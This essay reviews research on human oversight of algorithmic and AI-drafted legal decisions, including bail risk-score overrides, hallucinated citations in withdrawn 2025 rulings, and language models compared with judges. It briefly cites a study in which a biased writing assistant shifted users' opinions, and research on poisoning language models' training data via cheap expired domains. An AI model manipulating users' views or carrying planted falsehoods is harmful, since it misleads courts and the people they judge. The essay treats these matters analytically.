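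This counts against the idea that people find computers especially authoritative. It doesn't conflict with Skitka's results, because the studies made different comparisons. Skitka compared people with and without an aid. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared machine advice with human advice, so they would have found no difference even if participants had followed both blindly. Their participants also saw the prediction and the contrary evidence side by side, without a joystick to distract them.

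The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence: people accept advice when it fits a stereotype they hold and examine the evidence more closely when it doesn't. Participants did this as much with the human expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

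Only the third experiment used civil servants (1,345 of them), and it did not find selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and the civil servants might have differed from the public even without the scandal. In these experiments, therefore, only ordinary citizens showed selective adherence, although the Kentucky overrides look very similar.

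Another Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system on police officers. They trusted and followed its recommendations more readily when these agreed with their professional intuition. Adding an explanation made no difference to their trust. The study concludes that officers who don't trust software blindly may correct its mistakes, but will also resist it when it is right and they are wrong.

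In the example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer's catch rate would then vary with the kind of error. Of the 50 errors, she may catch most of those that surprise her and very few of those she would have made herself. A tool trained on an institution's past decisions would tend to make the errors that its staff find natural.

### Draft rulings

All of these studies involved a short output, such as a score, a category or an instruction. A language model can give a judge several pages of finished prose with facts, authorities and reasons. Much less is known about how carefully judges read such text, and most of the public evidence comes from cases that went wrong.

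Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion contained invented quotations and misdescribed the results of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools and universities. His order named parties who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

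Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges about the errors and released their letters of reply that October. Neals wrote that a student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each judge said that his chambers had issued the document before doing its usual checks.

If those accounts are right, the errors got through because nobody checked the citations, not because a reviewer checked them and was fooled. A routine citation check would have found the errors, and the lawyers in each case did find them, within days in Mississippi and after about three weeks in New Jersey. Both cases involved well-resourced parties with a reason to read every line. An unrepresented tenant would be much less likely to notice the same faults in a ruling, so withdrawn rulings can't show how common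 the problem is.

A Georgia appeal the same summer, *Shahid v. Esaam*, involved an order in a divorce case that the husband's lawyer had drafted and the trial judge had signed. This is an ordinary practice in many American courts, but the order relied on cases that didn't exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw it out, fined the lawyer $2,500, and said the fictitious cases had probably come from generative AI. Judges were signing other people's drafts long before software could write them, but software has made it easier for anyone to produce a convincing one.

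In experiments, at least, competent people have let AI errors through. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with one of two AI tools or without AI. Using o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, improved the students' work, but they also handed in more invented material. The other tool, which retrieved real legal sources, did not noticeably increase the amount of invented material. Newer models and tools may invent less, and a student in an experiment has less to lose than a judge. The study also measured only the errors that remained in the finished work, so it doesn't show how many the students had found and removed.

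A draft might influence people's opinions as well as their accuracy. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant, based on the older model GPT-3 and set up to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it, and in a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also shifted. The participants had no file to read and no duty to be impartial, so the result is only an indication of how a one-sided draft might affect a judge.

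### Why a draft may be harder to reject than a score

The most obvious difference between a score and a draft is how much extra work a judge takes on by disagreeing. Suppose she needs an hour to read a file and three hours to write a ruling. With only a score, she has four hours of work whether or not she agrees. With a draft, she can finish in an hour if she agrees, but needs all four if she doesn't. If she trusts the summary at the top of the draft, she may spend less than an hour reading the file.

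A score also leaves most of the decision to the judge. A judge who learns that a defendant is at moderate risk of missing court still has to decide what that risk justifies, and she has her own views about burglary, youth and family ties. Albright's result supports this part of the explanation, because judges' behaviour changed when the state added a recommendation to a prediction they already had. A draft ruling supplies both a recommendation and the reasons for it.

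Those reasons can make a wrong answer look right. A judge who sees a score of 7 for someone who seems harmless may be puzzled enough to reread the file. A draft gives her reasons to think the same defendant is dangerous, and it may leave out facts that don't fit. She would have to look for those facts without a prompt, and in Skitka's second experiment no instruction or reminder reduced the errors people made by missing something they weren't prompted to notice.

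A judge can also tell a language model which way the case should go, and it will draft a ruling that agrees with her first impression. She will find the draft trustworthy if she responds as Dutch police officers did. If her impression is correct, the draft only saves time. But judges sometimes discover while writing that an argument doesn't work, so if her impression is wrong, using the draft removes a chance to notice.

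Several things could instead lead judges to check a draft more closely than a risk score. A draft shows its reasoning, which gives a careful reader far more to test than a number does. Judges are also trained to read one-sided documents sceptically, and they do so every day with lawyers' briefs. And a judge signs a ruling in her own name, so an invented citation embarrasses her personally in a way that a mistaken risk score doesn't. Judges have probably become more careful about citations since the withdrawals of 2025, but that would do little to catch errors in how a draft weighs the facts.

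So the claim that judges will accept drafts more readily than scores is a reasonable inference from several separate findings, but not an established fact. A direct test would give judges the same files with a score, a bare recommendation or a full draft, and plant the same wrong outcomes in all three. It would also have to give them a realistic amount of time, since a judge who knows she is being watched and has no other work to do will probably catch errors that she would approve on a normal working day.

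## When people overrule the machine, are the decisions better?

A reviewer who reads every file carefully can still end up with more wrong decisions than the machine would have made alone. Suppose once more that a system drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of the errors, but she also replaces 30 of the 950 correct drafts with wrong decisions. The result is 60 wrong decisions, 30 that she missed and 30 that she added, compared with 50 if she had signed every draft unchanged.

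Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more decisions than she spoils. If every decision is a yes or a no, more than half of her overrides must be right, and only 20 of these 50 were. Getting more than half right becomes harder as the machine improves, because more of its decisions are already correct. The table shows the point at which a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors spoils as many decisions as she corrects.

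| Machine's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she can spoil before she does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10 per cent) |
| 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1 per cent) |
| 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4 per cent) |

An official who improved on the results of last year's software could therefore worsen the results of a better version, even if she works just as carefully.

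### Outcomes that nobody sees

To tell whether overruling the machine improves real decisions, a researcher has to know which decisions were right. Most of the research is about bail. When a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether he comes back for trial and whether the police arrest him again, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's choices determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

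Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Nine of those 70 missed court or committed a crime. The judge jailed the other ten, so the algorithm's total could be anything from 9 to 19, which might be better or worse than her 12. Released defendants with similar records may be a poor guide to how those ten would have behaved, because the judge may have jailed them for something the records leave out, such as a threat to a witness.

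### A simulation in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested an algorithm on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm used only information that judges had at the hearing.

The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used the fact that some judges release more people than others, although all of them see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, using only the known behaviour of people who were released.

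"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" simulated letting an algorithm decide which defendants to jail before trial. The algorithm reduced crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to about 42 per cent without more crime. These gains are large, but no court tried the policy, and the simulation had to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. Because the algorithm decided every case, the simulation can't show what would happen if judges received its advice and were free to reject it.

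Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that judges go wrong partly because they treat noise as signal. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe this kind of prediction as enormously difficult for anyone, so the mistakes aren't necessarily a sign of bad judges.

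### Judges who could override the score

The closest study of actual overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

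A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it recommends, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second reason is a disagreement about prediction. The study therefore compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate.

The missing outcomes are again the main difficulty. Cases in this city reach judges more or less at random, so the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then extend the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They did this separately for defendants below various risk scores. Many judges release nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the line often needs only a short extension. Without the random assignment, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have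 been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what one assumed about jailed defendants.

Using this extrapolation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent. When the researchers extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge and make best- and worst-case assumptions about everyone else, they still find that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse.

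They also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This is much less certain. About 15.9 per cent of the people judges released later committed misconduct, and an estimated 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have done so if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would change the 9 per cent figure by about six points.

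### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain it. Each judge's performance in the earlier half of her cases predicted her performance in the later half.

The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they overrode at similar risk scores. Experience, gender, race, party and having a law degree made no clear difference. Police work was the only background that did. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

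The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs, such as prior arrests, in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave much more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also harder on people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither is a strong predictor of misconduct. The weaker judges were more likely to demand money bail, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or drug treatment. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since a survey can't show why a judge made a particular decision.

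Most of what these judges knew beyond the algorithm's inputs came from a written report, which included the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning signs, such as mental illness or a threat to a witness. They usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders said little. Judges who hear proper argument might add more, but this study can't show whether they would.

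### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids some of these difficulties. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The judge saw the PSA only in randomly selected cases.

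Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found from the first data that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated risky.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues then asked whether the PSA made the decisions more accurate. They analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial, so their results are interim. One judge made all the decisions.

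Random assignment helps with the missing outcomes because both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The researchers can count how many such people the judge released in each group. If the judge released 20 more of them in the group with the PSA, the judge must have set unnecessary cash bail for 20 fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in the number of mistakes without knowing the total.

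The study found no significant change when the judge was given the PSA. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases without it and 24.5 per cent with it, so the judge did take some notice. But the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and made mistakes about as often.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. No group of defendants had their bail set that way, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits. Even so, the PSA would clearly have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They got a similar result when they asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide using the same information, though newer models might do better.

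This need not contradict the findings from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges, because the two studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as the judge did, so they tested how well it ranked defendants. The Dane County analysis tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, but only about 5 per cent of defendants went on to a new violent crime. Even if it had picked out every one of them, cash bail for the other 31 per cent would have counted as unnecessary. An algorithm can therefore rank people well and still produce bad recommendations if someone sets its threshold for cash bail too low.

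The Dane County result also comes from one judge. Since judges in the other city varied so much, a different judge might have gained more from the PSA or done worse with it.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks came from many fields, and a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations.

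On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Relative to the usual spread of results, the gain over people alone was medium to large (0.64), and the loss against the better of the two was small (0.23).

The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, an AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. Across all the experiments, showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made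 no detectable difference.

Whether the result is encouraging for courts depends on what a judge with AI is compared with. If the law rules out a decision by machine alone, the alternative is a judge without AI, and people with AI usually did better than people alone. If an agency only wants to minimize errors, and its software is already more accurate than its officers, giving the officers the final say would probably raise the error rate. However, results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers warn that laboratory tasks may not resemble ordinary use of AI.

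Most of these experiments predate current language models. Combinations of people and machines did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing between options. But only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain over the better of person or machine alone was too small to distinguish from zero. Drafting a ruling involves both writing and choosing between outcomes, so it isn't obvious which pattern it would follow.

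More recent legal evidence doesn't settle this. The experiment with law students in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) didn't test the AI working alone. *Man and machine*, the March 2026 research review, treats how accurate a tool is, how it compares with human judges and how it affects their decisions as three separate questions. It reports substantial gaps in knowledge of how judges respond to AI advice, and its main example is still the risk score.

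### Is prediction the right test?

All the bail studies score a decision by what the defendant did next. A legal decision also has to weigh liberty, fairness and the individual's circumstances. Two defendants may be about equally likely to miss court, but one would lose custody of her children if jailed. If the mother is slightly riskier, a judge who releases her instead of the other defendant will look like a worse predictor, though many people would say the judge made the better decision.

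This objection is stronger in some proceedings than in others. Angelova and colleagues chose bail because the law in the city they studied gives judges one aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Judges there may consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of risk. The researchers accept that sentencing has several legitimate aims and that its overrides are much harder to score, as with the Virginia judges who were lenient with young offenders.

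Even in bail, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its estimated cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness. In Dane County, when the outcome measured was missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable to the PSA alone only if demanding cash unnecessarily was at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to demand it from someone who then didn't appear. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive.

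Even overrides defended on grounds of fairness should be consistent and explicable. A judge who releases one mother for the sake of her children should do the same for the next mother in the same position, and should be able to say why. Many overrides seem to fail this test. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points in the shifts after someone in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The people they then jailed had nothing to do with that case, so no view about liberty or fairness explains the drop. The better judges showed no such reaction.

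Kentucky's overrides also look inconsistent, since Albright found that they differed between Black and white defendants at the same risk. The reasons judges give can mislead too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* found that judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. A written reason is still useful because someone else can check whether the judge applied it in other cases.

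### When an override is likely to help

The evidence that overruling the machine improves decisions is strongest when the reviewer has relevant information that the machine lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, though they couldn't have known about the fault. The researchers could identify the wrong scores by comparing them with the correct ones, without knowing what would have happened to each child. The study therefore shows that the workers noticed bad scores, but not that all their decisions were right.

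Extra information isn't enough to improve decisions if the reviewer can't tell which parts matter. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones but seem to have learned the wrong things from them.

Feedback should help with that, though there is less evidence for it. Bail judges get no feedback about the people they jail, which might be why experience made no clear difference in the mid-Atlantic city. A benefits officer who learns the result of every appeal, and of a sample of cases that nobody appealed, has a better chance of improving.

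Overrides should also be rare if the machine is rarely wrong. If it makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer overrides 180, at least 130 of those overrides must be mistakes. Angelova and colleagues cite research on hiring which found that managers who overrode a test more often ended up with worse employees. But in their own study, better and weaker judges overrode the machine about equally often, so a low override rate does not prove skill.

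None of these studies tested whether having to state a reason makes overrides better. Requiring reasons would at least let a court learn which reasons tend to accompany good overrides, which is more realistic than learning which judges override well. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues' estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how any individual judge had performed.

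## If the machine is as accurate, why should a person still decide?

The bail studies compared how well judges and algorithms predicted what defendants would do, and researchers could at least estimate which predicted better. A language model can produce a whole ruling, including the outcome and the reasons for it. Researchers have compared language models with judges by giving the models cases that judges had decided in earlier experiments.

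### The same case for judges and for software

*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 32 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a slightly modified real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied how well the decision under appeal fitted a precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, since sympathy is legally irrelevant, but sympathy influenced the judges instead.

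In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

They then repeated another experiment with a newer model. In the original, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which they had to choose which state's law applied. Some judges had to follow Wyoming's fixed rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to follow South Dakota's looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both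 parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

In Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, the judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 100 per cent, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 50. All these models date from 2025, and a court that picked either of the last two would have done no better than the judges.

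The judges scored about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would produce, but Spamann and Klerman (2023) explain in a later summary that judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to apply the older rule about the place of the accident. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* points out that the two states' laws differ both in how strict they are and in the result they produce. The experiment therefore can't show whether the judges found South Dakota's standard too vague or just preferred the law of the place where the accident happened.

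Posner and Saran suggest that a judge may depart from a standard on purpose, to avoid a result that seems wrong. This is a fair defence of the judges who applied South Dakota's standard, which leaves room for judgment, but a weaker one of those who didn't follow Wyoming's clear rule. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that some judges had simply made factual or legal errors.

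*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a much larger study, found the same rigidity in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Each case set a legal rule against what seemed fair in the circumstances. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

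In a court that used such a model, one line in its instructions could therefore decide how much mercy everyone gets. A human judge who is too strict affects only her own cases, and an appeal court can see that her colleagues decide differently.

The models also show some human biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including a version of GPT-5, for two biases that psychologists have measured in people. The halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think well of someone in other respects, was weaker in the models than in people, but the tendency to see victims as more virtuous was stronger. Results also differed between models and between runs of the same model.

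### What "accurate" means when lawyers disagree

*Silicon Formalism* could score each judge only because the researchers had settled the right answer in advance, which is often impossible. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats that average as a minimum standard and concludes that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately than judges.

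A model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose three judges choose four, six and eight years, and a model always chooses seven. The model is one year from the judges' average of six, while the judges are on average 1.33 years from it. But if the right sentence is four years, the model is wrong by three years and the judges by an average of two. The study is good evidence that the models were more consistent in these two cases. Consistency matters to two people who committed the same crime, but the study can't show that the consistent sentence was the right one.

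Models can also be very consistent and still contradict each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five AI systems, across 158,388 decisions, on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. Some legal economists think they should, because nobody ends up worse off, while others think people should keep their promises. In one version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. The models were giving advice, not ruling on a dispute, but a court that used one would risk taking a side in this debate through its choice of supplier.

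Some judges have asked language models a narrower question, what ordinary words mean, in search of a neutral answer. Posner described a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters say such answers are evidence of how people use language, and so leave less to the judge's own preferences. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that a speaker at a Harvard panel argued that the models can't stand in for an ordinary reader because their design involves random and arbitrary choices.

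There is therefore good evidence that machines are as accurate as judges on questions with a clear rule and a known answer, at least for the better models and in short written cases. Nobody has shown this for questions whose answer lawyers disagree about, and it isn't clear how anyone could. The arguments below matter most if machines are as accurate as judges, because they are meant to justify a human decision even in that case.

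### Someone to notice that the rule misfires

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns argues from individual justice, the idea that each case should be decided on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. An algorithm has to generalise, whether a programmer wrote its rules or it learned them from past cases. Binns concludes that only human judgment can provide individual justice.

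*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes two people harmed by automated decisions. Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance in the United States after an automated background check wrongly flagged her file, and the mistake was found only because one conscientious employee checked. An algorithm that ignored one of Tammy Dobbs's many health conditions cut her medical assistance in half, and it took a lawsuit to uncover the error.

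Better data and code would have prevented both mistakes, so neither shows that a person must decide when the machine is accurate. A better test is a case where the software applies the rule perfectly and the result is still wrong. Suppose a benefit stops when a claimant spends more than four weeks abroad, and one claimant spends five weeks abroad to give her sister a kidney. If the rule has no exception for this, accurate software will stop her payments. An official with some discretion could see that the rule was meant for people who have moved away.

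The usual reply is that discretion also makes decisions inconsistent. An official who helps the kidney donor might refuse someone who went abroad to nurse a dying father, and she might be more generous to people who remind her of herself. Kentucky's judges also treated Black and white defendants unevenly. Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with treating like cases alike.

According to Cox, the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq argues that defenders of human review tend to confuse the immediate gain from correcting one decision with the best long-run result, which may come from correcting the machine. If the agency adds an exception for organ donors, every later donor will benefit, including those who would never have thought to ask.

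This is a good answer for recurring exceptions. But somebody must first notice that the rule needs an exception, and software that is working correctly will not report a problem. The argument from individual justice therefore supports giving claimants easy access to a person who has the power to depart from the rule. It supports involving a person in every case only if the harm is serious and the people affected are unlikely to complain.

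Katz and Zamir's results strengthen this argument. A language model can read the claimant's letter about the kidney, which older benefit software couldn't. But if fairness has little effect on the model's decisions whenever its instructions mention the law, reading the letter won't help her.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

When a decision ruins someone's life, people want to know who is responsible. A machine can't resign, apologise sincerely or face a financial penalty, so it is natural to want a named person to answer for every decision.

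Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) shows how this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447. The Tempe crash also fits the pattern, because prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, whose own decisions had made the car less safe. The operator was watching television, so a person can deserve some of the blame and still take more than her share.

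The overpayment officer with 2.4 minutes for each file is in an even worse position. An angry claimant could blame her because she signed the decision. Her signature wouldn't identify the manager who set the quota or the supplier who wrote the software, and it might discourage the claimant from looking for them.

Responsibility can rest with an organisation instead. Britain's law on automated vehicles makes a company answer for how the car drives. A government could similarly make an agency answer for its software and give a senior official the power to switch it off. People would still need to control the rules and have enough information to know when those rules are failing, but a person wouldn't have to decide each case.

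Judges are a special case, because in most legal systems a litigant can't sue a judge over a wrong ruling. Judges answer for their decisions mainly by giving reasons, which the parties can challenge on appeal. In his lecture, Posner listed this among the main obstacles to replacing them. A language model can produce a plausible legal argument, but that argument may have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

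### Do human judges explain themselves any better?

Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that honest human judges often can't give such an explanation either. The reason is what philosophers call normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain after all the facts are known.

In a hypothetical case, a woman sees an empty self-driving car heading out of control towards a crowded junction. She hacks into it and makes it turn, but it hits a cyclist, who sues her. On one theory of the law, she has a complete defence because she acted to save many people. On another, she must still pay him damages, because nobody may use another person's body as a means of saving others.

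Suppose the judge thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct, and both treat the case as clear and a wrong decision as equally serious. Cox argues that the judge has no reason to prefer either side, so he can rationally toss a coin. But he can't rationally say so in his ruling. Both theories agree that a coin toss is the wrong way to decide, so a ruling that mentioned it would certainly be wrong, while a ruling that gives one theory's reasons has an even chance of being right. He therefore publishes reasons he didn't use to decide the case.

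Cox thinks the same problem affects less evenly balanced cases, in which judges use more sophisticated ways of dealing with their doubts. If so, requiring published reasons to match the real ones would count against human judges in the hard cases, where people most want an explanation.

The argument assumes that a judge shouldn't admit doubt, but some judges do. Rulings that call a case finely balanced and explain why one side narrowly wins are familiar in many courts. Cox is still right that the parties can appeal against the published reasons, and later courts can follow them, whatever the judge privately thought. A machine's published reasons could serve both purposes.

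Posner told his audience that in a close case he would rather have a person than a language model toss a coin, "so we can argue about it". A coin is equally accurate whoever tosses it, so his preference must rest on something other than accuracy.

### Who may decide in the name of the state

One possible reason is authority. A ruling binds the parties because a court issued it, even if it is mistaken. A law professor might write a better judgment on the same case, but nobody would have to obey it. Likewise, being more accurate than a judge doesn't give a machine the power to take someone's house.

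Legislatures decide who has the power to make legal decisions, and they could give it to a machine. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make certain benefit decisions, as long as an official is responsible for running it. Some constitutions may reserve the work of courts to judges, and data protection law adds rights to human involvement, but people can amend both. The argument from legal authority therefore shows only that a government needs permission to automate a decision, not whether the legislature should give it.

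Chandrachud's version is harder to answer, because he said that a judgment comes from someone who has taken an oath. A legislature can authorise a machine to decide cases but can't make it keep a promise. The practical worry behind the oath is that somebody might improperly influence the judge, and machines can be tampered with too. The Harvard panel heard about research in which someone could, for as little as $60, buy expired web domains and use them to plant a false fact in language models' training data. A tampered model could affect every court that uses it, whereas a bribed judge corrupts only her own cases. A supplier could also change how a whole court system decides by issuing an update. These risks are reasons for public control over the model and its updates, which a judge in each courtroom couldn't provide.

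### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make an argument meant to hold even if machines became better than people at deciding cases. They argue that because citizens in a democracy are equals, the people who pass judgment should themselves be open to judgment, so that each side could in principle be in the other's place. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that another jury could one day convict her. They think this knowledge makes judgment a form of self-government, and they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

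Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument requires the same law to apply to the judge and the person being judged, which it does. A critic could still call the reversal of roles mostly imaginary, because a federal judge with a salary for life is unlikely ever to face eviction or apply for housing assistance. But the argument doesn't require both people to be equally likely to end up in court.

This argument is more convincing as a reason for the public to want human judges than as a reason for the defendant to want one. A defendant would surely choose the machine if it would correctly acquit him and a jury of his equals would wrongly convict him. But the public has an interest in how the state punishes people that doesn't depend on any one verdict. The argument is also much stronger for a criminal trial than for two companies disputing an invoice, where neither side's standing as a citizen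 is in question.

Appeals to dignity often make a broader claim. Cox quotes Jones, the Georgetown scholar who warned of the ironies of automation law, as writing that treating a person in a wholly computational manner reduces their dignity. Defenders of machines answer that people can also treat each other without dignity. If dignity requires attention from another person, an official who signs a refusal without reading the file doesn't meet that requirement.

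### Would the law stop changing?

Judges also make law when they decide new kinds of case, and Amoroso and Tamburrini feared that software trained on old decisions would stop the law from developing. In 1932 the House of Lords decided *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. Most earlier decisions suggested that she couldn't sue the manufacturer, because a friend had bought her the drink and she had no contract with anyone. The judges allowed her claim to go ahead by three votes to two, and their reasoning became the basis of the modern law of negligence. A program whose accuracy was measured by how well it matched earlier cases would probably have ruled against her.

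Posner's lecture suggests one reason language models might have this problem too. They learn from what he called the "official story" of law, the reasons judges publish, not from the pressures and motives behind those reasons. If judges sometimes change the law while writing as though they were only applying it, a model that takes their opinions at face value will learn only to apply it.

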